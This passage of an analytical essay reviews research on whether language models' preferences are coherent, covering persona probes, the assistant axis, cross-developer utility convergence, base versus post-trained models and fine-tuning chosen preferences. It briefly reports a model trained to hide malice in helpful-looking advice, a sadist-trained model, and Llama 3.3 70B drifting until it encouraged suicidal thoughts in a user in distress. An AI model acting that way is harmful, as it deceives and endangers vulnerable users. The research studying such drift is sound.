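The evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.15 with the default assistant's. If the probe trained on the assistant always predicted what the assistant would like, its predictions should also correlate slightly negatively with the evil persona's utilities. Instead, they correlate at +0.24. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven personas and applied it to the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe predicted the new persona's utilities better than the original persona's own utilities did.

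This suggests that the personas share something, but they could share less than it seems. Suppose the assistant likes fiction and dislikes harm, the evil persona likes both, and the two features matter equally and vary independently. The two personas' utilities then have a correlation of zero. If the evil prompt only stops the probe from tracking harm, the probe will still track the shared taste for fiction. Its output would then correlate at 0.71 with the evil persona's utilities, well above the correlation between the two personas, without reflecting the evil persona's taste for harm. Gemma does show a smaller harm gap under the evil persona at the end of the request, where the team measured the transfer between personas.

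A correlation of 0.24 is also low, since the predictions then account for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Across pairs of the six non-default personas, the predictions correlate at 0.43 with the utilities of the persona Gemma is playing, but at 0.67 with those of the persona used to train the probe. A probe therefore mostly keeps predicting the preferences it was trained on.

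With the same total number of training tasks, a probe's average correlation on a new persona rises from 0.49 when it is trained on one persona to 0.71 when it is trained on four. This is the study's best evidence for a shared component, since a probe trained on one persona could be picking up a mixture of shared preferences and that persona's own.

The probes' weights are much less alike than their predictions. The average similarity between two personas' probes is only 0.09, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Gilg and colleagues point out that this low similarity doesn't necessarily mean the personas have separate representations. If two activations always rise and fall together, one probe can rely entirely on the first and another entirely on the second. The probes will then make the same predictions, even though their directions have a similarity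 of zero. Erasing one persona's direction and measuring the effect on another's choices would be more informative.

The utilities provide a test of how many values the context might be reweighting. If personas differed only in how they weighted the same two fixed sets of bids, two dimensions should account for nearly all the differences between their utilities, apart from noise. In a survey of 16 versions of Gemma, 15 with a persona prompt and one without, the first two dimensions account for 52%. Noise probably doesn't explain the rest, because utilities measured again with "You are a helpful assistant" added to the default prompt correlated at 0.975 with the originals. So if Gemma's personas are made by reweighting shared values, there must be more than two such values.

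#### Two failures in the larger model

The evidence for sharing comes mostly from Gemma. On Qwen, which is over four times larger, pushing along the preference direction did not shift choices by a comparable amount. Gilg and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts.

They also trained a copy of Qwen to be a sadist, so that the character was partly in the weights and not only in the prompt. The default assistant's probe and the sadist's probe each predicted their own character's utilities well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71. Across characters, the correlation was −0.10 for the assistant's probe on the sadist's utilities and +0.05 for the sadist's probe on the assistant's. We would expect this pattern if the two characters had separate values.

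Training a character into the weights doesn't always have this result. In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe transferred to all eleven trained characters tested. For one trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice, the probe's correlation was 0.25, even though that character's utilities correlated at −0.14 with the assistant's. The models differ in size, design and how the characters were trained, any of which could explain the difference.

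Gilg and colleagues raise the possibility that a smaller model has to represent its personas' preferences in a shared space, while a larger one can keep them separate. If so, greater scale could make each persona's choices more coherent without giving the model one set of values. A survey of the default assistant would detect the added coherence but not whether the personas share values. Two failures on one model are weak evidence for this idea. Repeating the persona tests on several sizes of one model family would test it much better.

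### How conversations change the character

Gilg and colleagues mostly told the model which character to play, but a conversation can move a model towards another character without instruction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the main difference between roles is how much they resemble the default assistant. On this dimension, the assistant is only 3% of the way from one extreme role to the other. It is much less extreme on the next nine dimensions, where it is between 27% and 50% of the way from the nearer end.

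Lu and colleagues then tracked this measure during conversations. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to the assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own workings moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis reduced such replies, so the drift contributed to the change in behaviour.

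Chen and colleagues use a related method in *Persona Vectors* (2025) to find directions for single traits, such as sycophancy. They subtract the average activations of one group of responses from those of a contrasting group (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Researchers can then monitor a trait as the context changes, and strengthen or suppress it, without retraining the model.

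Neither method measures how a model ranks outcomes, and a model could become more theatrical without changing its rankings. But drift between characters could explain some of the context effects in surveys. For example, writing a video script may move a model away from the assistant character, which may change its ranking of countries. Researchers could test this by repeating the writing-task experiment while holding the model's activations steady along the assistant axis. If the rankings then stayed the same across tasks, the change of character would be responsible for the original shifts. If they still shifted, the task must affect the model's preferences, or its guesses about what the user wants, in some other way.

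They would also need to retrain their probes as a conversation went on. Gilg and colleagues cite Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that features such as factuality can be reorganised within a conversation to fit the model's role. A probe trained on the first message could then fail by the hundredth even if the model's preferences hadn't changed.

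## Whether coherence comes from pretraining or post-training

The surveys of chat models can't show whether the coherence in a model's choices comes from pretraining or post-training, because every chat model has been through both.

If coherence comes from pretraining, models learn it from preferences that writers share. Writers disagree about a lot, but nearly all of them would rather have $500,000 than $10, and a network that predicts text better will pick up more of these regularities. Base models' choices should then fit a single ranking about as well as those of the assistants made from them, and larger base models' choices should fit better than smaller ones'. If coherence comes from post-training instead, base models of every size should choose much less coherently than assistants, and coherence should appear once developers train the model to answer as one character. More capable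 chat models would then be more coherent because they learn that character more thoroughly.

Coherence that appears only during reinforcement learning would fit shard theory much better than coherence already present in the base model, for which the theory has no particular explanation.

Post-training could change a model's values without changing how coherent they are. For example, it could reverse a model's preference for kayaks over horses and leave its choices as consistent as before. Much of the evidence is about which values a model has, so it bears only indirectly on where coherence comes from.

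### Agreement between developers

The best-known argument that coherence comes from pretraining is that models from different developers have similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utilities of every pair of models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of utilities have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity rises with MMLU score, both within and across model families. They call this utility convergence, suggest that pretraining on overlapping data causes it, and compare it to the way large models come to represent facts similarly.

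But they tested only chat models, and developers share post-training methods as well as text. Most developers reward answers that people find helpful and harmless. Wang and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025), which argues that training on human feedback penalises diversity and rewards consensus. Developers can also train on the output of other companies' assistants. Magpie, a public dataset that Mazeika and colleagues used in a later experiment, consists of examples generated by prompting an existing assistant. A preference that one company trained into its model could spread to other companies' models this way.

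Noise complicates the trend too. If two models' true utilities have correlation $r$, and a share $q_1$ of the variation in the first model's measured utilities is real rather than noise, and a share $q_2$ in the second's, then the measured correlation will be about

$$r\sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

Strong models can seem to have converged more than weak ones just because their utilities are measured with less noise. Suppose the true correlation between any two models' utilities is 0.9. If half the variation in two weak models' measured utilities is noise, their measured correlation is 0.45. For two strong models with only 5% noise, it is 0.86. Cosine similarity behaves the same way when the utilities average zero. Mazeika and colleagues could check for this by splitting each model's answers in half, fitting utilities to each half, and correlating the two sets.

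Newer models' preferences also agree, though more on some subjects than others. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers and found a typical correlation of about 0.79 between their rankings of ten types of question. Nearly all the models like explaining concepts and dislike recommending products or making ethical judgments. On occupational tasks the typical correlation is only 0.5 to 0.6, and for some pairs it is near or below zero. Given free time and a set of software tools, the models chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mathematical visualisations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

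On the occupational tasks, weaker models tend to agree with each other, and so do stronger models. Noise can't explain the agreement among weaker models, since noisy models should agree with each other least. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two groups were trained differently, or that some preferences appear only in more capable models. The weaker models are also mostly older, so they may share post-training methods common at the time.

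All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study are risk-averse, but the degree of risk aversion varies by a factor of nearly four. Shared pretraining text could explain why all of them are risk-averse, because much financial writing warns against risk, and differences in post-training could explain why the degree varies. But Meta's two Llama 3.1 models also differ, with a $\beta$ of about 0.009 for the 8B version and 0.005 for the 70B version. They probably had much the same pretraining text and similar post-training, so size seems to matter too.

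### Preferences that nobody seems to have trained

Pretraining would be a natural source for the preferences that Wang and colleagues call emergent, such as a taste for abstract reflection and an aversion to real estate work. The team don't draw that conclusion, and they list the lack of a comparison with base models as a limitation.

That caution is justified because training often has side effects. A developer who rewards correct answers to maths and coding problems might unintentionally produce a liking for any subject with clear concepts. The models' preference for technical work over retail and real estate would fit this explanation. Their preference for explaining concepts over troubleshooting fits less well, since coding tasks involve a lot of troubleshooting. A survey of base models would be more informative than guesses about what developers meant to reward.

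### One base model and its assistant

Ajayi and colleagues did test a base model, GLM-4.5 Base, on the ladders of gradually improving outcomes. Only 10.1% of its curves never fall, against 79.5% for the post-trained version, GLM-4.5 hybrid, without reasoning. This looks like strong evidence that post-training creates coherence, until one reads the other measures:

| Measure | GLM-4.5 Base | GLM-4.5 hybrid |
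|---|---|---|
| Curves that never fall | 10.1% | 79.5% |
| Average fit of the closest curve that only rises or only falls | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Curves with a significant rise | 87.4% | 79.1% |
| Ladders on which the step number helps predict choices | 99% | 98% |
| Prediction score on held-out choices | 0.794 | 0.942 |
| Prediction score with the steps shuffled | 0.592 | 0.698 |

By most of these measures, the base model responds to the quality on the ladder about as reliably as the assistant does. Its low score on the main test probably comes from the scoring method. The hybrid answered with a letter at temperature 0, so its win rates were mostly 0%, 50% or 100%. The team scored the base model from its log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the labels. These vary continuously, so even the smallest dip makes the model fail the test.

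Suppose a base model's win rates on the seven steps are 30%, 36%, 41%, 40%, 58%, 66% and 71%. A rising curve explains more than 99.9% of the variation, but the model fails because its win rate drops from 41% to 40% at the fourth step. Now suppose the same model, with the same preferences, has no label bias and must answer with the letter it gives the higher probability. Its win rates become 0% on the first four steps and 100% on the last three, so it passes.

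Random results would also pass much more often on the coarse scale than on the fine one. Seven different numbers can appear in 5,040 orders, only one of which never falls, so random results would pass about 0.02% of the time on the fine scale. Seven results that are each either 0% or 100% can form 128 sequences, eight of which never fall, so random results would pass about 6% of the time on the coarse scale.

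Ajayi and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but their averages support it. A curve that never falls has a perfect fit of 1. For the base model's overall average to be 0.964, the curves that fail must average about 0.96. The same calculation for the hybrid gives about 0.8, if completely flat curves count as perfect fits. So the hybrid's curves rarely fail, but their failures are large compared with the base model's frequent small ones.

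The averages also show that the base model's win rates weren't on the coarse scale of 0%, 50% and 100%. If they were, a failing curve that rises could have a fit of at most 0.92. About 10% of the curves pass, and at most 13% could be falling curves with a perfect fit, since the rest rise significantly. The overall average could then be no higher than 0.94.

An appendix to the paper instead describes the base model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction. That would explain a high fit alongside a low pass rate, because the fit is taken from whichever matches the data better, a rising curve or a falling one. But 87.4% of the curves pass a test for a rise, so this explanation can't be right for most of them.

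The base model does clearly worse on only two measures, the pass rate and the prediction score. The prediction score is the chance that a fitted formula gives a higher probability to a choice in favour of the ladder's statement than to a choice against it. Indecision limits how high this score can go. If a model picks the ladder's statement 65% of the time on half the pairs and 35% on the other half, even a perfect formula scores only 0.65. At 95% and 5%, it would score 0.95. Knowing the correct steps raises the score by 0.20 for the base model and 0.24 for the hybrid, so most of the gap between the models may come from decisiveness.

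The comparison therefore gives little evidence that post-training creates the order. It suggests that GLM-4.5 Base already tends to prefer better versions of an outcome, and that post-training makes its choices firmer. It is unknown whether post-training also removes the small dips or only hides them by rounding. GLM-4.5's weights are public, so researchers could settle this by also scoring the hybrid from log-probabilities. If its pass rate also fell to around 10%, the gap would be an artefact.

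Even then, the comparison would cover only one model size. The team also couldn't ask the base model to compare the steps of a ladder directly, because they had no suitable GPUs when they ran the experiments.

Ajayi and colleagues' own view is closer to the pretraining hypothesis. They think models acquire knowledge of values in pretraining but don't use it consistently unless they reason. Their evidence is that reasoning helps most on subjects where a model is already fairly coherent. For GPT-5.4, it raises the pass rate from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. They argue that if reasoning built coherence from nothing, it should help most where coherence is lowest. But the religion figure comes from a single ladder. GPT-5.4 has also been post-trained, so the knowledge that reasoning draws on could have come from either stage.

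### An earlier comparison with the opposite result

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones. The researchers asked the models roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and checked whether the answers stayed similar across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Base models were about equally consistent across topics, while fine-tuned models were less consistent on some, such as euthanasia, than on others, such as women's rights.

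The models are now old, and giving similar answers differs from having preferences that fit a ranking. A model that is unsure about everything can still score well on similarity. Suppose a base model supports euthanasia with a probability of 52% under one wording and 48% under another, while an assistant's figures are 95% and 70%. The base model moves by only 4 points and the assistant by 25, so the base model will score as more consistent on a measure that compares probabilities, even though only its majority answer flips. The base models' uniform consistency across topics would be expected if they were often close to undecided.

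The 2024 study and the ladders needn't conflict. Post-training may make answers more decisive, which helps on tests that score only which option wins and can hurt on tests that measure how far the probabilities move. Together, the two studies are mainly a reason not to compare base models with assistants on a single measure.

### How values change during post-training

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies. Preference optimisation then trains the model on pairs of replies, one marked as better, so that it produces replies like the better one more often. Many also add reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and coding.

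In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of several sizes on popular datasets and measured the values in the models' replies along the way. Supervised fine-tuning did most to establish these values, and preference optimisation afterwards rarely changed them much. When the team used artificial preference data whose values they controlled, the effect on the models' values depended on the algorithm as well as the data.

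In preference optimisation, a model learns only from the differences between the two replies in a pair. If both replies to a question about immigration take the same view and the better one is clearer, the model will learn to write more clearly without changing its view. The small effect of the popular datasets may therefore be due more to what those datasets contain than to a limit of the method.

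This is awkward for an account of values that relies on reward, because imitation comes first and seems to have a larger effect. A shard theorist could reply that imitation also strengthens computations, but during imitation, as in pretraining, one shard can't keep another from being used. Later reinforcement could still add values in the areas it covers. Wang and colleagues find it unsurprising that models like coding work, since developers train them heavily on it.

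The study measures which values the models express, not how well a ranking fits their choices. A model could adopt a new view on immigration in its first hour of fine-tuning without its preferences becoming more transitive. To learn when coherence appears, researchers would have to repeat a pairwise survey on each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training.

### Installing a chosen set of preferences

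Two teams have deliberately trained preferences into a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B in both cases. Mazeika and colleagues wanted it to choose as an assembly of US citizens would. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens, whose age, occupation, income and other details came from census records. The team assigned each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans at random. If a share $p$ of the six chose option A, the team trained the smaller model to reduce

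$$-p\log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B)$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the probabilities it gives to the two labels. This is lowest when the model chooses A as often as the citizens did. A second term kept the model's internal activity close to the original on ordinary text, so that it wouldn't lose its other abilities.

Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. The test questions were new pairs drawn from the same 373 outcomes as the 10,196 training questions, so each outcome had already appeared about 55 times in training. The model could do well by learning where each outcome stood in the assembly's ranking, without learning anything about outcomes it hadn't seen. Mazeika and colleagues also report that political bias fell, and that the model's open-ended answers matched its top-ranked option less often after training (30.0% of the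 time, compared with 36.6% before).

A model can agree with an assembly and still have incoherent preferences. A vote can produce a cycle even when each voter's preferences are orderly, and a model that copied the vote exactly would copy the cycle. Three shards can produce a cycle in the same way when each guides a third of an agent's choices.

Buchanan and Foster trained in a utility function instead. They chose a level of risk aversion $\beta$, used their formula for the value $V$ of each portfolio, and adjusted the model until its choices matched

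$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \kappa\,(V_A - V_B)$$

Here $\kappa$ sets how decisive the model is. They made two versions and tested both on new pairs of portfolios:

| Measure | Original assistant | Target $\beta$ of 0.0001 | Target $\beta$ of 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured $\beta$ | 0.009 | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Decisiveness ($\kappa$) | 0.039 | 1.001 | 0.719 |
| Variation the formula explains | 88.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
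| Transitivity checks passed | 99.4% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Equal treatment of identical portfolios | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Ignoring a useless third option | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Both versions ended up more tolerant of risk than the original. The paper says that each target lies within the 95% confidence interval of the measured value, but both lie slightly outside the intervals calculated from its own standard errors. The differences are too small to matter in practice.

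When one portfolio was worth 5 more than another, the original model chose the more valuable one about 55% of the time, while the trained versions chose it 99% and 97% of the time. Transitivity hardly changed, and in one version it fell. Post-training can therefore produce the decisiveness seen in surveys of capable models without making choices more transitive, at least when they were already almost perfectly transitive.

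It also made the model less sensitive to irrelevant details. On the formula's value scale, the shift caused by the useless third option fell from about 4 to about 0.1 in one version and 0.6 in the other. The raw scores in the table don't show this improvement because they depend on how decisive the model is.

Neither experiment shows where an ordinary assistant's preferences came from. Buchanan and Foster call the original model a "base model", but it had already gone through Meta's post-training. The experiments do show that a modest amount of fine-tuning can replace a ranking, so we can't dismiss post-training as too weak to have produced one. They don't show that the new preferences hold in other situations. Shard theory would predict that a taste for risk learned on portfolios weakens as situations become less like choosing a portfolio. Asking the same trained models about risky medical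 treatments or job offers would be an easy way to test that.

### Selecting one character from many

Coherence may come partly from pretraining and partly from post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) had already described chatbots as playing roles rather than having a single identity.

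On this account, post-training can raise coherence without making any character more coherent. Suppose a base model switches between two characters whose rankings and weights match the earlier 60/40 example of two shards, so that single answers form a cycle 24% of the time. If post-training makes the more common character speak 95% of the time, the probability of a cycle falls to 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 5%. The model would appear much more coherent in a survey after post-training, even though both rankings came from pretraining and neither has changed.

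The account would also explain how a one-line instruction could give Llama 3.3 70B a separate ranking for each simulated politician, since the model would already contain the characters. Lu and colleagues provide further support with their finding that the assistant axis exists in models before post-training, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. The assistant therefore seems to build on characters already present in base models.

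Scale could make preferences more coherent through both pretraining and post-training. A larger base model should keep a character's tastes more consistent, and post-training may fix a larger model more firmly in one character.

However, fine-tuning can evidently create preferences as well as select existing ones. It is hard to believe that any character in the training text had a risk aversion of 0.0001 on Buchanan and Foster's scale and followed it with almost no error. It is still unclear how much this happens in ordinary post-training, where developers have broader aims than a single number.

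Persona selection and shard theory both predict that choices depend on context, but for different reasons. Suppose developers reward a model for taking risks in programming tasks. If the reward forms a shard, the risk-taking should show up mainly in programming and similar work. If the reward instead shifts the model toward a daring persona, the model may also favor risk in conversations about holidays and investments. How widely the risk-taking spreads would help distinguish the theories, although a shard attached to a broad concept such as "risk" could also have wide effects.

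### The comparison still to be made

None of these studies compares coherence at matched stages of training across several sizes of one model family. Such a comparison is feasible because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo 2 models in several sizes, with separate checkpoints for the base model and for the stages of post-training. Mazeika and colleagues' list of models already includes two of the finished assistants.

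Researchers would need to score every checkpoint the same way. They could read the probabilities of the two labels and correct for label bias as Buchanan and Foster do. A base model may not reply with a letter without being shown the format, so every prompt could begin with a few answered examples. These should be about plain facts, since examples about values might affect which character the model plays. The researchers would also need to compare checkpoints at equal decisiveness and include comparisons of plain facts, two controls that Mazeika and colleagues' survey lacked.

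The persona account calls for one more condition, in which the base model answers as a character in a transcript of a helpful assistant. The accounts would then predict different patterns. These figures for accuracy on held-out pairs are invented to show the shape of each prediction:

| Account | Small base model | Large base model | Large base model, assistant transcript | Large assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
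| Pretraining creates the order | 70% | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Post-training creates the order | 60% | 62% | 65% | 92% |
| Post-training selects a character | 60% | 70% | 90% | 92% |

High accuracy with the transcript wouldn't by itself establish selection, because the base model might be playing a coherent character with different values. The researchers would also have to check that its ranking matched the finished assistant's. Even a match could be misleading, because recent pretraining text contains many real conversations with chatbots. A base model could have learned the assistant's preferences from those, in which case its pretraining would include the results of another company's post-training. Base models trained only on text from before 2022 would avoid this problem.

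If the accuracy rose during post-training, the intermediate checkpoints would show when. A jump after supervised fine-tuning would point to imitation, while a jump after reinforcement learning would favour shard theory most. Testing the checkpoints would be fairly cheap, since Ajayi and colleagues spent about $228 on computing to run GLM-4.5 Base through all 100 ladders.
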